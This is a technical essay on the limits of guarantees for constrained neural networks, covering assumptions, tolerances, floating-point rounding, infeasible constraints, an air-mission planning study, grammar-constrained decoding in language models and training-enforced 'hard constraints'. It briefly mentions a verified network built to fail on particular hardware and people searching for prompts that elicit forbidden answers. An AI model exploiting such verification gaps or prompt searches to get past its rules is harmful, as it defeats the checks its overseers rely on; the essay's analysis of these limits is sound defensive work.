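Recent work on robots mostly accepts overestimates of reachable sets in return for speed or wider coverage. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds both controllers and learned models of motion with linear bounds that training can differentiate through. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends hybrid zonotopes to networks with memory, but it overestimates their reachable sets and only checks networks after training.

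## Checking what a guarantee covers

A proof about a constrained network covers only the network, inputs and constraint that it describes, and the system in use can differ from the proof in all three. Anyone judging a claim that a network always satisfies a constraint should ask:

1. Do the theorem's assumptions hold on every input?
2. How large a violation still counts as satisfying the constraint?
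3. How many iterations does the deployed program run?
4. Can rounding errors break the constraint?
5. What does the system return when no output is feasible?

Even with good answers to all five, the constraint itself may be wrong, which needs a separate check.

### Assumptions that fail on a few inputs

HardNet-Aff's guarantee requires the constraint matrix A to have full row rank for every input. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + x·y₂ ≤ 1, where x is the opening of a valve. The two rows are independent unless x = 0, when the valve is shut. If all the test data come from normal operation, with the valve open, the layer passes every test. But at x = 0 the matrix AAᵀ has no inverse, and the program may return "not a number" (an undefined result). A test that counts outputs above the limit misses this failure, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is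 false. Counting the outputs within the limit is safer, because an undefined result is then left out of the count.

The deployed network must also be the one the guarantee was proved for. Engineers often compress a trained network by deleting weights or storing them with fewer bits. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) point out that compression invalidates guarantees proved for the original network. They instead train controllers that are small from the start, needing only 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory.

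Their own guarantee is statistical. For scenarios drawn from a stated distribution, the probability that the controller breaks a constraint or performs worse than promised is at most ε, with a chosen confidence. This is weaker than guaranteeing that a hard constraint always holds, and it does not cover scenarios from other distributions.

### Tolerance, iterations and rounding

A claim that outputs are "100 per cent feasible" means little without the tolerance. Zhu and colleagues used 0.001 for trajectory planning and power flow but 0.0001 for their quadratic benchmark. The error a tolerance allows also depends on the units. If a model of a water network divides all flows by 500 cubic metres per hour, a tolerance of 0.001 on the scaled outputs allows an imbalance of half a cubic metre per hour. A steady error of that size adds up to 4,380 cubic metres in a year.

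The deployed system may also run fewer iterations than the published test, which can leave larger violations. Checking solution quality may not expose the difference. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of iterations in Πnet, its average objective value was close to the optimum well before all its outputs met the tolerance. Their own convergence proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited iterations, but the program they tested limits the number of iterations.

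Rounding matters most when an output lies exactly on a boundary, which is where many layers put the outputs they correct. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 break the limit y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.3. An excess this small won't affect a motor, but a program that allows no excess will reject the outputs. A small safety margin solves this for inequalities.

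Rounding can also invalidate a proof about a whole region of inputs. The SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that bounds the neuron's output by checking only the ends of an interval could therefore miss a slightly higher value in between. According to *TAO* (2025), proofs over the real numbers can certify networks that fail in floating-point arithmetic.

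The order of additions can also matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this with a network that passes verification but gives the wrong answer for most inputs on a particular system. The strongest check therefore uses the deployed software and hardware, although it covers only the inputs tested.

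### When no output is feasible

Constraints can contradict each other. In the cell-classification test from *DisjunctiveNet*, the layer for either-or rules, the probabilities of the cell types must add up to 1. If one rule required at least 0.6 for one type and another required at least 0.6 for a different type, no output could satisfy both.

When the constraints conflict, the layer skips the correction and returns the raw output, which lets training continue. The paper limits its guarantee to constraints that can be satisfied. But the raw probabilities look like corrected ones, so a user may wrongly assume that they satisfy the constraints. The raw output may even violate constraints that were not part of the conflict.

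The paper also leaves these cells out of its satisfaction score. Suppose 20 of 100 cells have contradictory rules and the layer satisfies the rules for 76 of the other 80. The score is then 95 per cent, although only 76 per cent of all cells have outputs that satisfy their rules. Excluding those cells is a fair way to measure the layer, but a user of the whole system needs both figures.

A deployed system should at least report the conflict. It can also relax the constraints, which *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026) suggests for controllers that might otherwise behave unexpectedly. Each constraint gets a slack variable that measures its violation, and the program minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. For example, y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1 contradict each other. If the first constraint's slack has ten times the weight of the second's, the program returns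 y = 2 and breaks only the second constraint. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which constraint the program should break. If some action is always safe, such as stopping the vehicle, the system can take that action instead.

### A correct output and a correct specification

A vehicle can crash even if the layer enforces its constraint perfectly, because the constraint itself may be wrong. If the blockage extends 1.3 metres to each side but the designer entered |y| ≥ 1, an output of 1 satisfies the constraint and the vehicle hits the blockage. Checking outputs against the constraint cannot reveal this error, so someone has to compare the constraint with the road.

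*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) uses a HardNet layer in a network that chooses one of 8,640 plans for a simulated air strike. A mission breaks the limits if too many crewed aircraft are lost, if one returns with too little fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. Chance affects the outcome, so no formula is available for the true constraint, the set of safe plans.

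The layer instead allows only plans in a certified set. It requires the logarithm of each uncertified plan's probability to be at most a large negative number. Each row of A applies to a single plan, so the rows are independent and HardNet-Aff's formula reduces to masking, which sets the probabilities of uncertified plans to zero and rescales the rest.

A separate procedure decides which plans to certify. It first rules out strike routes that cross closed airspace. Five classifiers, trained on earlier simulated missions, then estimate each remaining plan's risk of breaking a limit. A plan passes if the highest of the five estimates is at most 5 per cent. The procedure tests these estimates on the last quarter of the training missions and adjusts the threshold. In one scenario, 21 of the 400 missions used for this test broke a limit, and the procedure lowered the threshold from 5 to 1.3 per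 cent.

In 3,000 test missions, the plans recommended by this system broke a limit 16 times, compared with 1,325 times for a network trained without constraints. The layer worked correctly in all 16 cases, because it let through only certified plans. The violations occurred because certification relies on estimates and allows a small risk of violation. Bagci and colleagues warn that the word "hard" in the layer's name can be misread.

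The certified set always includes standing down, so it is never empty. But a recommendation to stand down can mean either that no acceptable plan exists or that the system has not certified one yet. In one scenario, the system stood down in two of three training runs, even though the unconstrained network had twice found a plan with no violations in 200 tests. A certified plan can also be useless. In another scenario, a certified plan broke no limits in 200 missions but destroyed no targets.

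### What to report

The results for a constrained network should include:

- **Violations.** Give the largest and the mean violation of each constraint in physical units. If one output in 1,000 is 5 over the limit and the rest are feasible, the mean violation is only 0.005.
- **Share of feasible outputs.** State the tolerance and how many inputs the score leaves out. Also give an upper confidence bound on the violation rate, which is 1.5 per cent after 200 tests without a violation.
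- **Accuracy cost.** Compare the network with an unconstrained one, and show feasibility next to accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' test on a 300-node grid, FSNet and Πnet had almost the same average cost gap, 0.112 and 0.106 per cent, but nearly all of Πnet's outputs were feasible and few of FSNet's were.
- **Latency.** Measure it with the deployed iteration limit, and include slow cases and fallbacks. In the cooling test, *DisjunctiveNet*'s exact layer made each prediction more than 28,000 times as slow as the plain network's.
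- **Shifted inputs.** Repeat the measurements under conditions that differ from the training data. The cooling test raised the temperature range from 0–40 to 18–45 °C and made requests to reduce power use more than three times as frequent.

A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate in one condition. In the air-mission study, one network trained to limit its average violation rate broke the limits in 3.4 per cent of test missions, within the permitted 5 per cent. But all the violations occurred in a single scenario out of five, where the rate was 17 per cent.

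### Masking tokens in a language model

Masking also works for language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for tokens that cannot lead to an allowed text and rescales the others. This can enforce a programming language's grammar or a data format such as JSON. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if such a procedure finishes a text, the text satisfies the grammar.

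Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for software developers, describes the results as "always valid" but lists exceptions. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the format. The text may also stop early at the token limit, which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, warns produces incomplete JSON. A program should therefore check why the model stopped before using the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that a grammar mask does not guarantee that a generated program does what it should.

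Masking also changes how likely the allowed texts are relative to each other. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model chooses each digit with equal probability. Restricting the model's own distribution to the allowed strings would give each a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four to be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

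The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce an allowed text if it continued without a mask. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17. Computing these chances exactly is intractable for real grammars, so Özgü and colleagues estimate them with a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. The small model only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee still holds.

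The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was used to measure the distortion. Over 14 grammars, a simple version of the correction reduced the average divergence from 0.16 to 0.04. This version took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for a method based on repeated sampling. In a smaller test on four database queries, plain masking was still best for one.

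*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures the distortion at each step. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of α before masking, the divergence at that step is log(1/α). This is about 0.1 for α = 0.9 and 4.6 for α = 0.01. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer, in JSON. It returned 27 in valid JSON, but the correct answer is 14.

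One solution is to let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then produce the JSON with the draft as context. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. Part of the gain probably comes from working through the problem in the draft, rather than from less distortion.

These methods need a precise test for whether an unfinished text can still become an allowed one. A grammar provides such a test, but "cause no harm" does not, because no agreed formula separates harmful texts from harmless ones. The same description of a poison may help a doctor or a murderer. A designer could mask particular words, but a paraphrase would get through. A classifier could block texts it rates as harmful, but the guarantee would then cover only the classifier's ratings, as with the certified plans.

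### "Hard constraints" in written principles

AI developers also use "hard constraint" in a different sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its model Claude to have. Anthropic says the document includes a list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. "Hard" here means that the rule is absolute, whereas most of the document relies on the model's judgement.

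These rules work through training. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the document to create synthetic training data. This training can make a forbidden response very unlikely, but unlike a mask, it does not remove that response from the set of possible outputs. The rules are therefore enforced more like soft constraints.

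Developers can still measure how often a model breaks such a rule. But a low rate on ordinary prompts is limited evidence, because people who want a forbidden answer will search for the prompts that produce one.
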